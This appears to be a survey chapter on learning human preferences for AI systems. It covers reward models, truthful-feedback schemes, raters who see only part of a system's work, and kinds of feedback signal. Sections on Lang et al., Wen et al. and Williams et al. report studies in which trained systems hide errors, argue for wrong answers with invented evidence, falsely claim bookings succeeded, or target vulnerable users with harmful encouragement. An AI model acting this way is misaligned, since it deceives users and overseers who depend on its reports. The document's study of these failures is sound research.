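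Distributional preference learning trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. In a test on a dataset where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, one version of the model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when it trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data, and 53% with both. The drop showed that the combined data mixed different standards, although the model had received no information about this.

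Predicting a range of scores for each response can make a chatbot safer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the jailbreaks. A distributional model that judged each response by the low end of its range did so for 13%, and was about as good at recognising helpful responses. But a wide range shows only that people's answers conflict, so a developer still has to find out whether the raters have different needs, apply different standards or are misreporting.

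### Rewarding honest answers

A designer can also try to make honesty worthwhile. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, covers several payment schemes for this purpose, including VCG payments and peer prediction. The main alternative is to give accurate annotators more influence:

| Scheme | Why honesty pays | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | A person pays for the harm her report does to others | Rewards that people can express in money |
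| Peer prediction | Honest answers help to predict other people's answers | Raters who do not coordinate |
| Weighting by accuracy | Accurate raters gain influence | A correct answer that becomes known later |

VCG payments are named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. In the example where Dev cares only about price and Elif only about quiet, Dev's lie gains him 0.25 but makes Elif 0.5 worse off. He would have to pay that 0.5, so the lie no longer benefits him. If he is honest, he pays nothing, because the system would have booked the guesthouse for Elif even without him. Elif pays 0.25 even though she is honest, because without her the system would have booked the motel for Dev.

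*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends this approach to systems that allocate resources and learn people's preferences from comparisons instead of exact valuations. Charging people for their opinions is awkward, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often unrealistic.

Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. The simplest version pays a rater when her answer matches another rater's, but this penalizes raters who honestly report a minority view. If she prefers B and thinks that 80% of raters prefer A, she is four times as likely to earn the payment by choosing A.

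A refinement called Bayesian truth serum also asks raters to predict how others will answer, and pays for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. A rater who prefers B will usually think B is more popular than others expect, so she expects B to pay more than A. For example, she might think 30% of raters will choose B but that the average prediction will be 25%. Neither version detects an error that all the raters share. Raters who agree in advance to favour the longer response can also collect the simple payment without reading anything.

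*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) uses influence instead of money to encourage honest reports. In each round, annotators state the probability that customers will prefer one response to another. The developer releases the system, observes what customers actually prefer, and reduces each annotator's weight in proportion to her average squared error. An annotator who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. If the developer multiplies her weight by one minus half her error each round, then after ten rounds of exaggerating she would have about 60% of the weight she would have had if she had reported honestly.

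Hao and Duan prove that the system's average error approaches that of the best annotator over time, while simple averaging leaves a gap that may never close. They also find that the median is not strategyproof, unlike in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla, because their annotators have a different goal. Carla wants the setting to be close to 0.8, whereas Hao and Duan's annotators want the system to select their own answer. Under the median, the annotators therefore all converge on a common answer, which may not be what any of them believes.

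The same assumption limits their method. An annotator who cares about the final system could answer honestly for months to gain influence, then use it to misreport on the one topic that matters to her. The method also treats unusual preferences as mistakes. A low-income student who reports that she wants information about grants would lose influence because most customers do not want it. Hao and Duan tested the method only on simulated annotators with randomly generated preferences. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) uses a similar definition of truthfulness, under which honest workers earn more influence or pay in the long run.

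These schemes are harder to apply when ordinary users provide the feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that a company cannot give anonymous users contracts or test them with questions whose answers it knows. It proposes filtering and weighting their answers using known differences in quality between models. This could identify careless users, but a strategic user could choose the better model's response every time except on the topic she wants to influence.

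### Evidence from real raters

There is little direct evidence that annotators misreport to steer language models. Most of the research proves what self-interested annotators would do and does not observe real ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but many may never learn it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Treiman and colleagues, but their annotators misreported to teach the system a norm rather than to outweigh other raters. Hao and Duan point to similar behaviour elsewhere, such as users who give scores of 0 or 10 to shift an average, and weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain. They suggest that forecasters do this to gain influence, although the reason may just be that forecasters expect more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine.

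The tests that Ghafouri and colleagues use to recognise real preferences do not reliably separate honest answers from strategic ones. A strategic rater can give the same false answer every time, so her answers may look more genuine than those of an honest person who is unsure.

Most annotators probably have very little incentive to misreport. Carla's exaggeration moved the average of three people by 0.07, but in a group of 10,000 it would move the average by 0.00002. If 500 people with her views did the same, they would move it by 0.01. Misreporting is therefore more likely in small teams that share a system, or in organised campaigns by companies or political groups.

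A designer can test for exaggeration by telling a random half of the raters that the system will average their answers and the other half that it will use the median. Honest raters should answer the same way in both groups. If answers are more extreme in the group that expects averaging, some of its members are exaggerating. The comparison measures how much the group exaggerates overall, but it doesn't identify who is exaggerating, because both groups will include people with sincere extreme views.

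## People who see only part of what the system did

Raters with no reason to misreport can still give misleading feedback, because they can judge only what they see. A traveller may approve a room without knowing which other rooms the system passed over. The problem gets worse when the system can influence what she sees. If a booking fails and the system can hide the error message, hiding it may be the easiest way to get her approval.

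### Learning from what people believe happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the person comparing behaviours sees only some of the evidence. She averages the values of the things that might have happened, weighted by their probabilities. If a blank screen means a booked room (worth 10 to her) with probability 0.8 and no room (worth 0) with probability 0.2, it looks worth 8. Her choices follow the Boltzmann model but depend on this apparent return. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it treats the apparent return as the true one. If each state of the world always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF favours whatever behaviour looks best to her.

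The two returns would agree on average if the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the system behaves, because she could then work out its average performance even if she saw nothing it did. But she can hardly know exactly how a system behaves while its behaviour is still changing in training.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how far the person overestimates and underestimates what the system does. If an outcome looks worth 5 and is worth 2, she overestimates it by 3 and underestimates it by 0. Averaging both errors over everything the system does gives

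apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

A system shows deceptive inflation if it increases both the overestimation and its apparent return, compared with some reference behaviour. The system does not have to intend to deceive. It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation but also lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

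Their Theorem 4.5 compares the behaviour that is best for the person with the behaviour that looks best to her. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that neither behaviour is best in both respects. The best-looking behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behaviour.

This follows from the equation above. The best-looking behaviour has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so the difference between overestimation and underestimation must have grown. If overestimation rose, that is deceptive inflation. Otherwise, underestimation must have fallen, and since the true return also fell, that is overjustification.

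### An installation error that nobody sees

In one of the paper's examples, a system installs drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. The person sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 to her and CUDA another 10, but she loses 5 if the system tries to install CUDA and fails. The system can also suppress error messages, and if it does so when the installation fails, she loses a further r because she dislikes hidden failures.

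A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. The system may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA and hidden the failure. If she gives a hidden failure the probability h, the log looks worth 1 − h(5 + r). A failure that appears in the log is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore begins to pay when

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5/(5 + r)

With r equal to 1, the threshold is 5/6, so hiding errors benefits the system unless she is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

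The table gives the average returns in two cases with r equal to 1. In one, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5. In the other, it succeeds only 10% of the time and h is 0.9:

| After installing the drivers, the system | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% success | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
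| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At a 50% success rate, hiding errors leaves the person half a point worse off than logging them but looks a full point better to them, so RLHF teaches the system to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. When Lang and colleagues trained a system on a simulated person's choices, it switched from hiding errors to logging them at the point the formula predicts.

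Greater suspicion does not solve the problem in general. If the installation has a 10% chance of success, the system should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious person may take the short log for a cover-up. RLHF therefore teaches the system to attempt the installation anyway, because a logged failure shows that it hid nothing. This behaviour is called overjustification. No level of suspicion would lead RLHF to the right behaviour here, because a hidden attempt always looks better than stopping. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise gets credit for a visible success.

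In another example, a system installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation of NumPy leaves no message unless the system turns on a long, detailed log that the person would rather not see. Success has a payoff of 5 and failure has a payoff of −1. If the installation works half the time and the long log lowers the payoff by 1, the best behaviour is to try installing NumPy without the log, which has an average payoff of 2.

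If she thinks that silence means success with probability 0.9, doing nothing looks worth 4.5 to her, so the system learns to skip the installation. If she thinks the probability is 0.1, the system learns to turn on the long log to prove that it did the work, which lowers the true return to 1.5. The system switches between these two behaviors at a probability of 0.3, so RLHF never produces the quiet installation she wants, whatever probability she assigns.

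### What a correct model of the person's beliefs recovers

When a Boltzmann-rational person sees everything the system did, her comparisons determine every return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues study the case where she sees only part of it, but the system knows exactly what she believes after each observation. They prove that her comparisons still determine the returns, except for a constant and a remainder they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity contains every change to the rewards that averages out to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. Such changes don't affect her comparisons.

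In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero. Suppose she gives silence a 50% chance of meaning success, and she chooses as if silence were worth 2.5 more than stopping after Python. The system can work out the value of stopping from other logs, because they contain enough of the same steps. It can then infer that a silent success is worth 5 more than stopping.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system would have hidden an error, so her choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she considers both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits her choices perfectly. So does a reward of 110 for success with error messages suppressed and −90 for success with them on. A system that adopted the second pair of rewards would suppress error messages even though it understood her beliefs correctly. Her choices don't limit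 how extreme these rewards can be, so in some settings the regret can be arbitrarily high.

Lang and colleagues tested the approach on their two examples, with a simulated person whose beliefs the system knew exactly:

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, h = 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, h = 0.9 | Tries and logs errors | Stops (best) |
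| NumPy, silence trusted at 0.9 | Skips the installation | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, silence trusted at 0.1 | Turns on the long log | Installs quietly (best) |

Modelling beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four settings, while ordinary RLHF never did. But the researchers attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the ambiguity remained and training happened to settle on a harmless reward function.

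The method requires knowing what people believe when they see a given screen, and beliefs vary from person to person. If the ambiguity is zero, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. But in a complex setting, nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about, such as whether a program now works.

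### When a helpful system withholds information

These failures come from a mistaken reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether a system that shares a person's goals would keep information from her. They study assistance games in which the person and the system each see only part of the situation. They count an action as interference if it gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world.

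A system that shares a person's goals often has reason to let her see what it did. Suppose a system tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose 0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the system turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation succeeded, and gains 0.5 on average. More generally, a system that has no information she lacks never has to interfere with what she sees to achieve the best result.

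A system that knows more than a person may interfere with what she sees in order to pass on what it knows. Suppose she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Four are available, but only one is compatible with her other software, and only the system knows which. She has a one-in-four chance of picking the right version from the full list, but she always gets it if the system removes the other three. Once she knows that the system removes incompatible versions, the short list is more informative than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is never necessary if one judges the system's whole strategy, including what she can infer from knowing it, instead of each action separately. The system also doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell her which version to choose, although messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

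A system may also interfere to find out what a person wants. In the paper's example, a person chooses between two computers on a shared cluster and cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors. Both available computers are built for ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only a minor preference between brands. If the system makes one of them look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals the preference the system needs to schedule her later jobs, but she has chosen based on a false description.

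If she can tell the system her preferences, it has no reason to use this trick. Emmons and colleagues prove this for a pair who can send each other messages freely. In that case, the system also doesn't need to hide things to convey what it knows. Without a way to send messages, she could still signal her preferences through an agreed code, such as taking the first computer whenever she prefers graphics machines, but few people would think to do this.

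A system may withhold details from someone who makes mistakes, even when it has nothing to convey or find out. Suppose a person must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She can learn which is right from a short summary, and would then expect it to be worth 4. The full manual also includes its exact value. If she follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because she often errs when she knows the right setting is worth only 1.

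The advantage depends on β. When β is 0.3, she gets 3.41 with the manual and 3.07 with the summary, so a system that withheld the manual because it overestimated her reliability would make her worse off. The argument also depends on the Boltzmann model describing human error well, which Emmons and colleagues did not test on human participants.

They did simulate the trade-off between passing on information and destroying it. There are five products, and each is worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees only the first number. The system knows the second for some of the products, and can hide products from her before she chooses. When it knows the second number for two of them, one can calculate the average result exactly for a person who picks at random and for one who always picks the highest number she can see:

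| Products hidden | Picks at random | Picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If she picks at random, the system should hide all but one product and so make the choice for her. If she chooses well, it should hide only the least promising one, because hiding a product wastes what she knows about it. Simulations across a range of β values between these extremes showed the same pattern. They also showed that a system with no private information should hide nothing, and that a system should hide more products the more private information it has.

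A system that withholds information therefore does not necessarily have the wrong goals. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems tell people when they filter something and let them override the filter. For example, a booking page could show three hotels, a note that the system removed nine others, and a button to bring them back.

### Raters misled after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human raters under time pressure. Language models either wrote programs or answered questions about long passages, choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage, while ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the judgments of answers against keys that people had written without time limits,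 and the judgments of programs against a full set of tests.

They trained the question-answering model on two different reward models. One was general and had learned from users' comparisons of chatbots, and the other had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but the raters approved more:

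| Training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote.

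Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was a normal case of RLHF. They inspected the code for the question-answering task and found that the reward models never received the passage that the questions were about, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model received such a short extract that in 86–88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. The original researchers replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

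Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original set-up. They did not repeat the study with human raters or rerun the programming task, where the code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

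The raters in the original study did approve more wrong answers. But the training signal for question answering carried almost no information about correctness, so those results probably exaggerate the effect of RLHF with a reward model that can check the passage. Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying incentive is real, and they say it has already led commercial systems trained on user feedback to mislead people.

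### Training on users' approval

User feedback is free for a company, but users often see less of the system's work than a paid annotator would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for a booking, and the booking tool returns an error that only the system can see. Users tended to rate the system lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather.

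The researchers then had another language model screen the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the system learned to discourage bookings instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapist chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the system learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations from such a system has a 36% chance of finding none of these users. Standard tests for toxic or flattering responses did not detect the change either. Adding ordinary safety training improved the system's scores on those tests but did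 little to reduce the harmful advice.

Paid annotators are harder to target, because the system usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its response. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators. The users in this study were all simulated, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters. The results therefore show that the incentive can affect a model's behavior, but not how often current systems act on it with real people.

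### Systems that change the preferences they learn from

A system can also earn better feedback by changing what people want. Suppose a traveller likes quiet trips but would rate each one only 6 out of 10, because quiet hotels are scarce and mediocre. She would rate her first three lively city trips 2 each, then come to enjoy cities and rate every later one 9. Over five trips, quiet bookings earn the system 30 points and city bookings 24. Over ten, quiet bookings earn 60 and city bookings 69. A system that plans more than seven trips ahead therefore gains by changing her taste.

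Williams and colleagues draw on research by Carroll and colleagues, who demonstrated incentives of this kind in recommender systems and doubted that the known remedies would be enough without unrealistic assumptions. Several researchers expect the problem to be worst when a system plans far ahead, as in the example. But when Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, it was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour significantly.

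In a shorter experiment, the system did influence simulated users' decisions. These users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the system's later replies more highly, so the system learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but a system could look for the few users who would react this way.

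Showing the traveller everything would not solve this problem. She could watch every search and understand every booking, and her rating of 9 would still be sincere. Her ratings cannot show whether the system served her well until someone decides whether her old or new taste counts. Some changes in taste are welcome, as when a person discovers a kind of trip she is glad to know about.

### Comparing ratings with partial and full information

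A designer can test whether a system exploits what people can't see by having some raters judge a random sample of its work from the usual screen and others judge the same work from the complete record. In the CUDA example with 50% success, a system that logs its errors would get an average rating of 3.5 from both groups. After it learns to hide them, the average falls to 3 on the complete record but rises to 4.5 on the usual screen, so a designer who collected only the usual ratings would see an improvement.

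The gap between the two groups' ratings can close even as the system's behavior gets worse. In the case with 10% success, a system that stops after the drivers averages −4.4 on the usual screen and 1 on the complete record. Once it learns to attempt the installation openly, despite the likely failure, both groups give it −2.5. The gap disappears because both groups now understand exactly what the system did. The designer should therefore judge progress by the ratings based on complete records and use the gap to locate the cause of problems.

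The complete record has to come from something the system can't alter, such as the hotel's own list of reservations. Raters also need enough time to use it, since raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage and were still misled. Developers can't rely on their impressions instead, because a convincing wrong answer can fool them too. If the system might treat some users differently, a random sample of conversations should include extra cases from the groups most likely to reward bad advice. Those cases should come from the same kinds of conversation that the system trained on.

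The designer needs a different comparison to detect influence on preferences, because full information would not change the ratings. The designer can record people's preferences before they start using the system, then randomly assign some of the people to a version that does not learn from feedback. If the other people's preferences change more, and move towards whatever is easiest for the system to provide, the learning system is probably causing the change. The designer can then describe the change to people from both groups and ask whether they would have wanted it.

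## Choosing and combining kinds of signal

If ratings reward a system for hiding its errors, a designer can replace them with another kind of signal, or add one that fails in a different way. The table compares six kinds that people send on purpose:

| Signal | What it conveys well | What it costs the person | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which of two options is better, including options she would never pick herself | Seconds per answer, but many answers | It covers only the ways in which the two options differ |
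| Rating | Roughly how good one option is | Seconds, plus the effort of keeping to a scale | Her scale shifts with her mood and expectations |
| Demonstration | What she would do in a particular setting | Time and skill | Clumsiness looks like a preference |
| Correction | What is wrong with the current plan | Attention at the moment something goes wrong | She corrects only what she notices |
| Free language | Reasons, conditions and attributes nobody listed | Little effort | The system misreads vague words or obeys a mistaken remark |
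| Written specification | Rules for many cases at once | Long drafting and review | Rules conflict or leave gaps |

### How far each signal narrows the possibilities

Suppose a traveller has ranked five hotels in her mind and never makes a mistake. There are 120 possible rankings. If she books her favourite from the full list, which is a small demonstration, 24 rankings remain. If she instead compares two of the hotels, 60 remain. Booking the same hotel again adds no information, but seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to find the full ranking, which the system needs when her favourite has no rooms left. If she books first, five comparisons are enough, so combining the two takes six steps instead of seven.

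*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* reports a similar pattern for a simulated teacher that knows the true reward function and never errs. The researchers measured what share of possible reward functions on a small grid still fitted the teacher's signals. With up to 20 signals of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and the off-switch. After 15 to 20 signals, comparisons left a share nearly as small as demonstrations did, while additional corrections and off-switch signals brought little further reduction from early on.

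The paper proves that, with unlimited signals, comparisons leave fewer possibilities than any of the other three. A correction, for example, amounts to a comparison between two paths with the same starting point. A complete set of comparisons therefore includes everything corrections could show, and also ranks paths with different starting points. This result holds only if the person can compare any two paths, however different, and never tires.

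Signals from a single setting can leave some of a person's preferences unknown, however many signals are collected. If every hotel in town has a lift, a traveller's choice of hotel doesn't show whether they need one. The paper proves more generally that if paths in a second environment can differ in ways that no two paths in the first can, even unlimited signals from the first will leave at least one wrong reward function that signals from the second could rule out.

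The paper's method therefore chooses settings before it chooses signals. It lists every constraint on the reward function that some signal in some layout could supply. It then picks the layout that adds the most new constraints, repeats this until the chosen layouts cover the list, and picks signals within them in the same way. The researchers tested it on 50 layouts of a plain grid and 50 of a grid with lava, and kept ten of each out of the teaching. The table shows how many layouts the method used on average:

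| Signal | Plain grid | Lava grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Off-switch | 5.8 | 12.0 |

With every kind of signal, regret on the ten unseen layouts was zero in the plain grid and close to zero in the lava grid. The same number of signals drawn at random left some regret in every case. Combining demonstrations with another kind also brought regret close to zero, but single kinds had already done so, leaving almost no room for improvement.

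The teacher's choice of individual signals mattered more than the kind of signal. When signals were chosen at random in the lava grid, the off-switch even worked better than comparisons, because the simulated teacher pressed it just before the robot reached lava, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they crossed. Designers cannot copy the method exactly, since it relies on a teacher who already knows the reward function, but they can collect signals in different settings instead of collecting more in the same one.

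### Six kinds of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks: six in which a body learns to walk, run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm, and three driving tasks. No people took part. The researchers computed ratings and comparisons from the true reward function, and took demonstrations and corrections from systems that had already mastered the task. The other two kinds were descriptions, each a score for a group of similar moments, and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a reward model on about 10,000 signals, used that model to train a new system, and scored the system by the true reward.

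In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced systems that performed as well as the experts. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations worked best for swimming. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice in RLHF, did no better overall than other kinds of feedback, but they lost relatively little performance with fewer signals. Descriptions were usually the least sensitive to noise.

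The success of simulated descriptions is weak evidence that descriptions from real people would work as well. Each simulated description gives a number for a single moment, while a comparison gives one answer about two stretches of up to 50 steps. Nobody could score 10,000 combinations of joint angles and speeds, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

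They then combined all six reward models by averaging their predictions, and in another version gave more weight to the models that were more certain. The combination matched the best single kind of signal on a running task, but on a walking task it did no better than the single kinds did on average. In earlier trials on the running task, every pair that excluded corrections beat both of its members, while corrections, the weakest kind there, reduced the performance of combinations that included them. A plain average gives a poor signal as much weight as a good one, so a designer should test each kind separately before adding it.

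### Whether alignment requires language

People find it easier to say what they want than to compare many options. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested this with robots meant to assist people with paralysis. Participants watched recorded videos of a robot and gave their preferences through a questionnaire, by comparing pairs, and in their own words. They found using their own words substantially less burdensome than comparing pairs on every scale of a standard workload survey.

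Sentences can also carry more information than comparisons. Suppose a traveller belongs to one of eight equally common types and describes what she wants. If the system mistakes her type 20% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the other seven, her description carries 1.72 bits, about nine times as much as a comparison she gets wrong 25% of the time.

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. LaCroix treats aligning an AI system as a case of delegation, in which one party acts for another. On this account, problems in delegation arise mainly because one party knows something the other doesn't, so alignment requires a way to transfer information. The more complex the missing information, the richer that means of transfer must be. LaCroix concludes that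 complex cases of alignment require language because it is uniquely rich.

LaCroix argues that unequal information matters more than conflicting aims. Conflicting aims alone don't cause trouble, because a fully informed principal can control the agent by contract, as Laffont and Martimort showed. Two parties who want the same thing can also fail. If one picks a number and both win only when the other guesses it, they will usually lose unless they can communicate. LaCroix doesn't claim that language is enough to align values, since people who share a language still fail to align theirs.

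This argument works best when the person holds the missing information and the system aims to use it, as in the guessing game. But LaCroix's economic examples mostly concern information that the agent holds, such as its skills or actions nobody saw. Crawford and Sobel's result shows that if the agent's aims conflict with the principal's, a richer language doesn't make the agent's reports more believable, so the principal still needs to check them.

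The premise that language is unique also depends on what counts as language. LaCroix's main reason for it is that language is compositional. The meaning of a long expression depends on its parts and how they combine, so a limited vocabulary can produce unlimited messages. A traveller can ask for "somewhere quiet, unless the children are coming" even if nobody has ever asked her about that condition. Programming languages and mathematical notation are compositional too, and in the earlier draft LaCroix grants that a linguistic system need not be a natural language. But if code counts, a reward function written as a program already satisfies the requirement, and the argument is no reason to prefer ordinary sentences.

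Simpler signals can also be enough when the system already has a complete list of possibilities. Comparisons can identify one of 1,000 profiles, although it takes many. LaCroix replies that behaviour is too ambiguous to learn from and only a proxy for values, but both points also apply to speech. The woman who asked for the shortest flight but usually bought cheap ones left the system just as unsure what she valued. LaCroix argues more convincingly that asking is much faster than watching, since a system may not be able to wait until it has seen enough behaviour when stakes are high.

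Language also lets a person add to the list. If a booking system records only price and distance, a traveller can't express a preference for quiet by comparing options, but can type the word, though the system must then be able to use it. These points support LaCroix's weaker claim that language is highly valuable for aligning values, but they don't establish that it is always necessary.

LaCroix doubts that today's language models meet the requirement, on the grounds that they learn the form of language without its meaning. But the argument itself requires only functional understanding, which a designer can test by checking whether a sentence changes the system's behaviour as the person intended.

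### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions from descriptions and relates the two to how autonomously the system acts. An instruction, such as "book the guesthouse", tells the system what to do, while a description, such as "quiet is worth €10 a night to me", tells it what is good.

Suppose an instruction gets the traveller the best room for this trip, worth 10 to her. On later trips in other towns the guesthouse doesn't exist, and the system's own guesses are worth 5 on average. A description leaves the system to work out which room to book, and because she can't mention everything, its choices are worth 9 each time:

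| Trips | One instruction | One description | An instruction for every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 10 | 55 | 90 | 100 |

Instructions are better if she is always there to give them and doesn't mind the effort. If each takes effort worth 2 to her, ten instructions leave her with 80, and one description leaves her with 88. The more the system has to decide without her, the more a description is worth. If a system follows her instructions correctly but does badly whenever she is away, she has probably told it what to do but not why.

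### Learning from written criticism

Developers can train language models on criticism in words instead of scores. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders these methods by how much of the criticism they keep. Some train a model on the full text of a criticism together with the revised answer. Others reduce the criticism to a single number, which loses the reason for it. For example, "too noisy" and "too far out" might both become two stars out of five.

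*Critique-GRPO* (2025) shows how much the wording of a criticism can matter. In its maths example, the shortest criticism is only a verdict that the solution is incorrect. Another adds the correct answer, 7/25, and a third kind goes through the solution step by step before the verdict. If half of all solutions are wrong, the verdict alone carries 1 bit. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely answers carries almost 10 bits, but doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. The step-by-step criticism might show this, but a language model writes it and can make mistakes.

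*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes training a model to produce responses that match given feedback, first on existing examples and then on new ones it generates. A user could then ask for a response that people would call brief and complete, even if that combination never came up in training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) includes a method that keeps the numerical reward. The model answers, receives a written criticism and also writes its own. It then revises its answer once with each, and training rewards the first answer and both revisions. This encourages the model to learn to criticise its own answers when no outside criticism is available.

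The survey warns that a model trained on full criticisms may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. A traveller might complain that a guesthouse is beside the railway when it is not, and the system would drop a place she would have liked. To detect this, a designer can insert some false criticisms and count how often the model follows them. This check is easy for a maths problem with a known answer, but when a remark expresses a preference, the designer first has to separate what the person wants from what she believes about the world.

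### Conflicts in written specifications

AI developers also write specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. A specification can cover cases that no annotator has seen, but its rules may conflict. Suppose a booking company tells its system to respect customers' wishes and to protect their interests, and a traveller asks for the cheapest room in town, which is in a building with no fire escape. One annotator may reward the system for booking it and another for refusing, and both can cite a rule. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that such conflicts give annotators and training algorithms a lot of discretion over which principle comes first.

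*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested published specifications by generating more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to put one value before another, and comparing the responses of twelve leading language models. The researchers found principles that contradict each other, wording open to several interpretations, and rules too coarse to separate better responses from worse ones. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often.

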